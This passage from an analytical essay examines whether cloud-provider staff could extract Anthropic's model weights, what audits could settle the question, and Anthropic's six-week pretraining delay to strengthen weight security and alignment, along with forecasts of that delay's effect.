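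The employee then explained that he meant people authorised to access the weights. The standard would still cover someone at a cloud provider who could reach the machines without that authorisation, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people. This is more reassuring, but it doesn't match the footnote, which refers to access to *systems that process* weights and so, read literally, excludes a technician who maintains those systems. The employee said he wasn't sure why it was worded that way.

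The critic and a defender of the cloud companies disagreed about whether a provider's staff could technically take the weights. The defender pointed out that Amazon designed its main server system so that no operator can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in the claim. The critic answered that people with physical access have defeated many such systems. Anthropic had published a paper on what a data centre would need to protect a running model, and the critic took this as a sign that ordinary data centres didn't yet meet those requirements.

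Anthropic says publicly that it requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. These controls should stop an ordinary administrator acting alone. They are less likely to work if a partner's executives have decided to help the thief, because the partner runs the controls and keeps the logs.

Three kinds of evidence would do much to settle the question. Anthropic could state whether partners' staff count as insiders and how many people fall into each group. It could also say whether the weights can be read anywhere outside protected memory and who holds the keys. The most useful evidence would be a test in which independent experts, with the provider's cooperation, got physical access to a working machine and tried to extract the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed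 something similar. He wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Such a test would have to include the cloud providers to answer the critic.

On the public evidence, the critic has shown that the wording is unclear and that a determined provider might succeed, but not that Anthropic is probably in breach. Much of the case rests on guesses about hardware that only Anthropic and its partners can inspect.

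### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to strengthen the protection of the new model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which dates the delay from November to January.

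It makes sense to do this work before a run starts, because each checkpoint is worth more to a thief than the one before, and changing the network or the access rules during a run could interrupt work on thousands of chips. Six weeks is still short, since the spring drive seems to have taken longer and RAND expects some of the strongest defences to take years. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The article conflates this delay with a separate pause in releasing new models, which Anthropic imposed because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

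Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and replacing some outside software with its own, Deutscher reports. Code written in-house can't arrive with someone else's malware in it, as LiteLLM did. But Anthropic's engineers will have to find and fix flaws in that code without help from the many outsiders who use a popular library.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and adds that the model probably underestimates it slightly. The delay is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so staff can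 keep testing ideas on smaller models and use the results when the large run begins.

Both could be right, because a product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers even if the company's research has barely slowed. Lifland finds two or three days disappointing because he wants AI development to go much more slowly. The same estimate is encouraging for a company deciding whether to improve its security, since it suggests that a developer can hold back one large run to do so and lose very little progress, as long as its researchers have other useful work.

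Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable ones would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that keeping to the wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

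One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and planned to spend those weeks on its later training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant deception. Anthropic's training schedule would show whether the delay was real, and the outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to check it. They come from organisations including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and have what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Anthropic will therefore have to decide how closely to restrict these evaluators too.
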